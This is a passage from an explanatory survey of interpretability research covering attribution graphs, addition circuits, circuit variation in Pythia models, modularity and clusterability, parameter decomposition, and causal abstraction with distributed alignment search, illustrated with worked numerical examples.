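TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the target is active on two tokens out of ten, with activations 1 and 9, and the source is active on the same two, with activations 4 and 2. If the virtual weight is 0.5, ERA is (4 + 2)/10 × 0.5 = 0.3. For TWERA, the average product of the two activations is (4 + 18)/10 = 2.2 and the target's average activation is 1, so the result is 2.2/1 × 0.5 = 1.1. This is close to the source's contribution on the token where the target is strongest, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A source that is never active alongside the target scores zero on both measures, even if its virtual weight is 50.

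Ranking the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for Ultimate frisbee. But many connections with tiny virtual weights moved to the top because their features are often active together. The ranking therefore depends on co-activation as well as connection strength, and Ameisen and colleagues say that TWERA changes the ranking more than removing interference would require.

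Inhibition is a worse problem. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and both formulas give zero, as they do for a meaningless weight. The link between familiar entities and the "can't answer" features could disappear this way. The formulas also leave out everything that passes through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand, with exceptions such as the features for harmful requests, which take input from features for many kinds of harm. And because the weights belong to the transcoder, patterns in them may not hold in the original model.

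### Addition, where every input can be checked

Interference also shrinks if researchers study only the features active on a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of numbers below 100, starting from a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

In the graph, separate features on each number represent its last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. At the "=" sign, one path computes the last digit of the sum. It goes through a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 (written _6 + _9) to features for sums ending in 5. Two more paths estimate the sum, one more precisely than the other, and lead to features for a sum near 92. Together, the "near 92" and "ends in 5" features activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

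The _6 + _9 feature is necessary because of a limit on what one feature can compute. A feature that reads two numbers directly adds one amount for the first number and another for the second, and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature of this kind for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals on those two problems add up to the same value as its totals on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four amounts occur in both pairs. If the first two totals both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. An intermediate step is therefore needed, and Ameisen and colleagues call the features that provide it lookup-table features.

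Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each supernode to the negative of its original value. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 95, and left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate sizes did the reverse. When the "ends in 6" features were inhibited, the model confidently answered 98, as it would if both numbers ended in 9 and the tens digit stayed the same. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but the model answered 91, and they caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. Inhibiting the _6 + _9 features spread the answers over a range of 5.

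To generalize from one sum, they ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and drew an operand plot for each feature, a 100 by 100 grid that shows for which pairs of numbers it is active. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid of points. Each plot describes its feature completely within this domain.

The researchers then took the virtual weights among only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these problems. Most of the remaining connections make sense given the plots of the two features they link. Features for a particular number feed lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 get input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. The graph for 36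 + 59 is one example of this pattern. The method needed no co-activation formula here, probably in part because most of the computation happens at the "=" sign, after attention heads have copied the two numbers there. Few other tasks allow researchers to list every input, and the plots cover only one way of phrasing the problem.

Ameisen and colleagues adapted their plots from Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied individual neurons and proposed that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". On this account, some neurons respond to properties of the two numbers and others promote particular results. Each neuron follows a simple rule about a range of values or a remainder, and the model reaches the correct answer because the rules reinforce each other there. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar grouping among transcoder features and also traced the connections between them, through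 which simple rules about the input build up to more exact rules about the output. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last layers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark instead grouped the computation by directions in the model's activations that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. They found that these few directions preserved much of the model's performance. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. However, remainders can't describe some important features, such as one for sums beginning with 95, and the transcoder may not divide up the computation in the most economical way. The evidence for parallel rules in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one way of grouping them.

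### One circuit for a whole dataset

When researchers can't list every input, they take a sample and look for one circuit that works across it, as Wang and colleagues did with their 15 templates. Marks and colleagues do this with sparse autoencoder features as nodes, producing sparse feature circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites their analysis of subject-verb agreement as an example. A circuit found this way could depend on the sample as well as the model. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single indirect-object prompts form clusters, but the prompts in different clusters also differed in structure.

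In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. In their copying task, a model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth word next. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. After removing the extremes, they divided the frequency range into five bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, so that the most common tokens in each band are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. They kept only whole lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. This left 703 words in each of four bands. The rarest band had too few words, so they analyzed it separately. A control condition drew words from all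 four bands in proportion to their frequency.

The ACDC algorithm found the circuits by going through a network's edges one by one, replacing each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, and removing the edge if the output hardly changed. Three independent samples for each combination of five models and five conditions gave 75 circuits. The similarity between two circuits was the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in either.

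| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

Based on circuit structure alone, the models seem to treat rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words are also bigger. They transfer better too. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on the two more common bands, whereas circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7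 per cent on the rarer ones. But most of the variation has nothing to do with frequency, since even two circuits for the same band in Pythia-1.4B share well under half of their edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences matter. They took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that ACDC had selected for one band only. Between 81 and 97 per cent of the resulting gain in accuracy carried over to the other bands (fourth column of the table), which suggests that the edges selected only for rare words, for example, are mostly not specific to rare words. The added edges helped slightly more on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, where 1 is perfect. This advantage vanished when the researchers replaced the removed edges' activations with zero, but in the larger models that also reduced accuracy to near chance, so the test could have missed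 a small effect.

A more direct test does not use the circuits. It replaces a model's internal state at the last position with its state on another prompt and checks whether the model then gives the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different bands.

The tests can also detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. ACDC circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. When they repeated the frequency experiment on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure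 but transferred well. The larger circuits for rarer words did not reappear, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

Keeping only the edges common to every circuit is too strict, because several routes can work and the search often picks a different one. In Pythia-1.4B, those edges keep 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in the four larger models. This majority vote requires several searches, and the copying experiment took about 736 GPU-hours.

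Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all conditions this way, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99, but when they kept only the selected edges, it was between 0.12 and 0.62. The looser test makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete and hides that quite different sets of edges can do the same job. They therefore recommend testing individual edges and running every circuit on every condition before concluding that two circuits work differently.

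The circuits overlap much more in their components than in their edges. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer, as induction heads do, belong to the shared core. Previous-token heads are also overrepresented in this core in every model. Thus, the functional classes from the hand-made circuits are more stable across searches than the exact edges between their members.

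The comparison could still have missed some differences. ACDC decides whether to keep an edge for all positions at once, a practice Haklay and colleagues criticize. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a circuit for either would include both uses and would transfer too easily. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how the importance of shared edges is spread over positions and found a small but reliable difference between bands, but they did not search for position-specific circuits. They also did not look at features inside components, so two circuits with the same heads could still differ in the signals those heads respond to, just as name mover 9.9 responds to different signals in Franco and colleagues' two clusters. It is an open question whether circuits made of features vary as much from one search to the next.

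## Do networks contain modules that can be found without choosing a task?

Researchers found all the circuits described so far by starting from a behaviour, such as copying a word or naming a capital. If a network consists of modules, they should also be able to find the modules by examining the whole network, then work out what each one does. "Module" can mean a set of components with strong connections to each other or a set that the network uses together, and these sets need not be the same.

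### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used the first sense in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They represented image classifiers as graphs with neurons as nodes. An edge connects two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The method uses only the weights, without any data.

They measured how well a graph divides into clusters with the normalized cut, or n-cut. Let W(X_i) be the total weight of the edges that leave cluster X_i. Let vol(X_i) be its volume, which is the total edge weight at each neuron, added up over the cluster's neurons. Then

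n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i) / vol(X_i).

Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The edges a–c and b–d have weight 4, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 1. Every neuron then has a total edge weight of 5, so any pair has a volume of 10. If a goes with c and b with d, edges of total weight 2 leave each cluster, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Pairing a with d and b with c gives 1.6. Grouping the neurons by layer gives 2, the maximum for two clusters, because every edge then crosses between them. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads outside it, which is 20 per cent for the best division. (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the sum, so its values are on a different scale.)

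Finding the best division exactly is intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, as ADAG does for attribution profiles, and set the number of clusters to 12. Because any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters, they also ran a control in which they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result. They repeated this 50 times for each network, or 100 times for the large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The table shows some of their results, where lower values mean stronger clusters.

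| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, small photos, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
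| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Pruning here removes the smallest 90 per cent of weights. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. Before training, the fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so training usually made them more clusterable. All six ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. But the clusters are weak. In the pruned digit classifier with dropout, about 70 per cent of a cluster's edge weight leads outside it, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling.

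Clustering seems to come from learning, not just from the training procedure. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When Filan and colleagues made the random dataset small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles.

The evidence that clusters do separate jobs is indirect and mixed. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image and made the label depend on their sum, so that a network could usefully process each half on its own. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on pairs of identical digits. The researchers also expected a mixture of two unrelated tasks, recognizing digits and counting lines, to produce stronger clusters than either task alone, but it did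 not. They did not remove any clusters to see what the network could no longer do.

The results were similar with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with two clusters none of 40 networks was more clustered than its shuffled versions. Repeated training runs gave similar n-cuts, which shows that the amount of clustering is stable, but not that the same clusters form each time.

### Training networks to be clusterable

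Filan and colleagues also tried to strengthen the clusters. One method adds a training penalty on three eigenvalues that indicate how easily the graph divides. In small digit classifiers, this lowered the n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

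The other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning, fully connected digit classifiers had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with normal starting weights, and accuracy was almost the same. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, the clusters began as an arbitrary wiring pattern that training left largely in place. The n-cut doesn't measure whether each cluster has its own function.

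### Features that are active together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, started from the second sense of "module". They took a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens. Two features co-occur if both are active somewhere in the same block. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient,

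φ = (n_11 n_00 − n_10 n_01) / √(n_1 n_0 m_1 m_0),

where n_11 counts the blocks in which both features are active, n_00 those in which neither is, and n_10 and n_01 those in which only the first or only the second is. Under the root, n_1 and n_0 count the blocks in which the first feature is active and inactive, and m_1 and m_0 do the same for the second.

Suppose each of two features is active in 10 blocks out of 100. If they share 8 of those blocks, φ = (8 × 88 − 2 × 2)/900 = 0.78. If they share only one, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. A simpler measure, the fraction of blocks in which both features are active or both are inactive, would be 0.96 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, because most features are inactive in most blocks.

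Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to these coefficients and called the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third cluster mostly separated the prose into short messages and dialogue in one cluster and scientific papers in another.

Li and colleagues checked the lobes against the features' directions in activation space, which the clustering had not used. They clustered the features again by the similarity of their directions and measured how well the two divisions agreed, with shuffled labels as a control. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, with random directions as a control. The two results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from chance. With thousands of features, even a modest association can be many standard deviations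 from chance, so these figures rule out a fluke but don't show that the lobes are sharply separated.

All five co-occurrence measures tested recovered the code and mathematics lobe, but the paper reports lobes for only one dictionary, at one layer, and includes no interventions. Because the blocks are long, the method probably groups features by subject matter. It cannot easily distinguish features that take part in the same computation from features that merely appear in the same kind of document.

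*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides neurons into broad modules, in this case the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It labels each module using a language model's summaries of the texts that strongly activate it. With ten modules, one covers algorithmic programming. With 20, that module becomes several narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. The labels are sensible at both settings, so it is hard to say that either number is right. Labels of this kind also describe when a module is active, not what the model would lose without it.

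*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question but starts from chosen tasks. It finds circuits for 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The circuits for two tasks used overlapping neurons if the tasks rely on the same brain network in humans, and distinct neurons otherwise. This is evidence that circuits follow a division known from neuroscience. Because the researchers chose the domains in advance, the study can't show whether another division would fit the models better.

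### Splitting the weights into parts

Strong connections and shared activity don't show that a network needs a group of components to compute something. Parameter decomposition makes ablation part of the search. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an attribution-based version, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The method aims for components that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. They tested it on toy models and described scaling it up as unsolved.

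A later, stochastic version tests components by ablating random combinations of them. Researchers used this family of methods to find induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task, and applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all of a small language model except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters.

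Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, u_c, to the layer's output. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from absent to complete. Training aims to keep the output nearly the same whatever the factors are. The method picks some factors at random and chooses others adversarially to change the output as much as possible.

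This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents have equal and opposite effects, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the stricter test counts both as important. It also rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text while all the others are marked as unimportant. Such a decomposition would reconstruct the output perfectly without explaining how the model works, but it fails when the adversary turns on some of the components that belong to other texts.

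The finished decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. Several experiments tie particular ones to a job:

- One attention head in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head. The decomposition instead attributes the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that spans several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents in turn, only the one from this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.
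- Two subcomponents seem to help the model close an angled bracket. Removing them lowered the probability of ">" from 54.7 per cent to 15.8 and 24.3 per cent individually, and to 4.6 per cent together. The model moved towards other closing marks, such as ")".
- Another is active at the start of text emoticons. The researchers changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, and the edit worked with limited side effects. A conventional small weight update, trained on 947 examples, did better. They also chose this example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

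The first result complicates the sorting of attention heads into functional classes, because a head can match the definition of a class and still be only one of the places where a mechanism operates. However, this result comes from one small model.

The decomposition also misses some of what the model does. When the adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of unimportant subcomponents, the model's predictions changed by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where 0 means no change. With 320 steps, they changed by 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to hold up against every adversary, because tiny leftover effects can add up in ways that rarely occur in practice.

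### Merging the parts by description length

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may use several matrices in several layers. To find such mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents that the model needs at the same tokens. They choose the grouping with the shortest description, measured by

cost = Σ_i s_i × (log₂ k + α r_i).

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens at which the model needs at least one subcomponent in group i, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in that group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which group is in use, and the last term measures the length of the description of the group's contents. The constant α sets the balance between these two terms.

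Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that log₂ k is 10, and α is 1. Two separate subcomponents, each needed at 100 tokens, take 2 × 100 × 11 = 2,200 bits. If they are always needed at the same tokens, a merged group takes 100 × 12 = 1,200 bits (ignoring the tiny change in k). If they overlap at just 10 tokens, the merged group is needed at 190 tokens and takes 2,280 bits. Merging saves bits when the overlap is at least 17 tokens.

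The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually one of the pairs whose merger gives the lowest value of the objective it minimizes. Some randomness in the choice keeps it from getting stuck on a poor early merge. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective. The user doesn't set the number of clusters directly, but α largely determines it, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully.

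The method compares subcomponents only at the same token. An induction head's queries and keys act at different positions, so the method could miss that they belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues also rarely used the clusters, because they found single subcomponents interpretable enough. Their interventions therefore provide much stronger evidence for individual subcomponents than for the larger mechanisms that clustering is supposed to reveal.

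### A second run and a larger dictionary

Because of feature splitting, the units a transcoder finds depend on its size. Parameter decomposition seems less sensitive to size. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this test. Transcoders used more features whenever they had more available.

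Changing the random seed is a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent from one run with the most similar one from another run, then averaged the similarities of these pairs. An average of 1 would mean that the two runs found identical directions.

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Output directions of subcomponents | 0.48 |
| Input directions of subcomponents | 0.52 |
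| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Clusters of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoder features, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, usual training | 0.61 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions, so it is lower than either. Even so, the runs agree far better than chance, though far from completely. Transcoders did better when trained as usual to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues instead trained them to reproduce the model's final predictions, as in their own method, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

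They are unsure how much weight to give these figures, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. Clustering could have removed some of the disagreement if different runs had split the same mechanism in different ways. But clusters score barely higher than single subcomponents, so clustering removed little or none of it.

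## When does a group of components count as a variable in an algorithm?

Bushnaq and colleagues built their clusters from the network alone, then had to work out what each one did. Researchers looking for high-level variables start instead from a proposed algorithm, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The theory of causal abstraction defines success for this strategy, whereas the methods for building supernodes have no such definition.

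### The definition

The definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from others. In the low-level model, which represents the network, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. In the high-level model, which represents the algorithm, the variables are a few quantities such as "the sum of the first two numbers". Researchers intervene on a variable by overriding its rule and holding the variable at a chosen value.

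Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined constructive abstraction, a strict way of grouping low-level variables. Each high-level variable X has a cell, which is a set of low-level variables that no other high-level variable may use. A map turns each setting of the cell into a value of X. Low-level variables that belong to no cell are ignored. In the *Causal Abstraction* version, the map may be undefined for some settings of the cell, but every value of X must correspond to at least one setting.

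The test concerns interventions. Let i be an intervention on one or more whole cells of the network L, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm H, and let τ apply all the maps at once, so that it translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i)

for every such i. Intervening in the network and then translating the result must lead to the same place as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

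Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables X, Y and Z into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Ameisen and colleagues measured a supernode by adding up its members' activations. This is safe only if the rest of the model responds to the total, regardless of which features make it up.

The same mistake can occur when researchers merge values. *Causal Abstraction* breaks every grouping into three operations (ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values) and illustrates them with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three neurons compute

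y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂,

and its output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the neurons have the values 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The example ignores y₃ by connecting the inputs directly to the output, merges y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and reduces the values of this variable to the answer to a yes-or-no question: is x₁ at least as large as x₂? The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no.

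*Causal Abstraction* presents this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network. The algorithm gives the right output for every input, but it fails the test above. On the input (7, 3), y₁ and y₂ are 4 and 0. Putting these values into the run on (5, 3) makes the network output (4 + 0 + 8)/2 = 6. The algorithm still outputs 5, because the answer to its question is yes for both inputs. The network uses the size of the difference, which the last merge discarded. A variable with the value x₁ − x₂ would pass the test.

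The answer also depends on which interventions researchers allow. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the first model copies X₁ into X₂, while in the second the two variables are independent. If researchers may set only X₁ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second, the models behave identically, although only the first contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring that the translation of values determine the translation of interventions.

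### Swapping a value between two inputs

A group of neurons has too many possible settings to try them all, and most never occur when the network runs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses interchange interventions, which set a group only to values that the network produces on some input.

They illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose the researchers think that S is stored at a location L₁. They take a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), and make the same swap in both models:

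1. In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source input. Putting 9 into the run on the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, they record the activations at L₁ on the source input, run the base input with these activations at L₁, and read off the output.

An output of 12 would match the prediction. An output of 6 would mean the network doesn't use L₁ here, and an output of 15 would suggest L₁ already holds the sum of all three numbers. An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because swapping a, b or c alone would produce it. The researchers would then need other pairs of inputs.

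With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network gives the predicted output on all of them, and a second location passes the same test for c, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Real networks seldom pass every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

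where D is the set of pairs of base and source inputs, the sum runs over these pairs, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every base input is its own source, the formula reduces to how often the network and the algorithm agree without any intervention.

The choice of pairs affects the score. If the source has the same value of S as the base, the algorithm predicts no change. A location that has no effect on the network's output would pass all such swaps, and if they made up half of D, it would score at least 50 per cent. A score therefore means little without a baseline from the same pairs.

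Interchange interventions also spare researchers from working out the map by hand. Whatever activations L₁ has on (4, 5, 6) stand for 9, because the algorithm gives S the value 9 on that input. Setting a location to zero, by contrast, may produce activations that don't stand for any value of S. *Causal Abstraction* notes that this way of building the map breaks down if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm assigns them different values, in which case the hypothesis is wrong for that location.

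Geiger and colleagues compare their method with probing and attribution. A probe is a classifier trained to read a quantity off the activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. An attribution score measures a location's causal contribution to the output as a single number, which doesn't reveal what the location represents.

They applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A known tree-structured algorithm finds the answer for these sentences. A BERT-based model got 88 per cent of a hard test set right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly follows the algorithm's structure, but showed no sign of it in the LSTM.

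### Why whole neurons and heads often fail

Constructive abstraction gives each variable its own components, which doesn't work if neurons are polysemantic. *Causal Abstraction* gives a minimal example of this problem, in which two neurons store two bits, x₁ and x₂, in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The network recovers the bits by undoing the rotation and outputs 1 only if they add up to 2.

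| x₁, x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (base) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 (source) | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Swapping x₁ from the source into the base should give the bits 1 and 1, and so an output of 1. If researchers treat the first neuron as the cell for x₁, the swap produces the activations 1.28 and 0.94. Undoing the tilt gives 0.88 and 1.32, which sum to 2.20, and the network outputs 0. Swapping only the second neuron fails too. Swapping both works for this pair, but it would also carry over x₂ whenever the two inputs have different values of x₂.

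Attention heads pose the same problem. For example, patching the whole output of an S-inhibition head replaces both its token signal and its position signal.

### Learning the group with distributed alignment search

Researchers can fix this by changing coordinates before forming the cells. In the tilted network, the dot product of the activations with r = (0.94, −0.34) gives x₁ exactly. It is 0.94 × 0.34 − 0.34 × 0.94 = 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. Researchers can therefore swap in the source input's x₁ by adding 1 × r to the base activations, which gives (1.28, 0.60), the network's state for the bits 1 and 1.

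Here the tilt is known in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns the directions by gradient descent instead of testing possible groups one by one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure. For a variable X, it goes as follows:

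1. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and a number of directions k. The matrix R has k rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and call the activation vectors at that place h_b and h_s.
3. Replace h_b with h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b) and finish the run on the base input. This sets the k chosen directions to their values on the source input and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged.
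4. Compare the network's output with the output that the algorithm gives after the same swap of X. Adjust R to reduce the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and desired outputs, and repeat with new pairs. Only R changes, not the network.

Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, ideally on pairs not used in training, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own set of directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an additional set for activity that does not affect the behaviour. The group is then a set of directions rather than a set of neurons or heads, but it still satisfies the definition once researchers rewrite the network in the new coordinates.

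The size of the group, k, still has to be chosen. The study of number variables trains a separate matrix for each candidate size and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask whose entries, between 0 and 1, determine how much the source contributes to each direction, so the size is learned along with the directions. This method, Boundless DAS, made it practical to compare several candidate algorithms for a price-comparison task in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

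A perfect match from DAS doesn't necessarily show that the network has computed the variable. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect alignments in two experiments, one testing whether two objects are equal and the other whether one word entails another. Within the groups it found, the representation of entailment split into smaller representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality didn't split into representations of the objects.

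The same thing could happen in the addition example. If L₁ held a and b side by side, swapping both from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, the same result as if L₁ held their sum, so all million swaps would succeed. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look for a smaller group within L₁ that holds a alone. Another objection is that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network, which is why standard DAS allows only rotations.

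### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score such as 70 per cent means that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a misleading description of the network. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then used DAS at each of its 12 layers to look for seven quantities: each number, the sum of each pair and the sum of all three.

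Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be located separately. At layer 11, only the total could be located. No partial sum had perfect accuracy at any layer in between. The sum of the first two numbers was more accurate than the sums of the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it can use the first but not the third.

The total itself scored 100 per cent at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model. It requires only that some group of 256 directions contain all the information that determines the output, so it is always correct but doesn't explain how the network computes that output.

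They propose that the network is in different stages of the computation for different inputs, so that no single algorithm fits all of them. In a combined causal model, each input belongs to one of several algorithms, and inputs that fit none go to the trivial model. This produces two measures. Faithfulness is interchange intervention accuracy, and strength is

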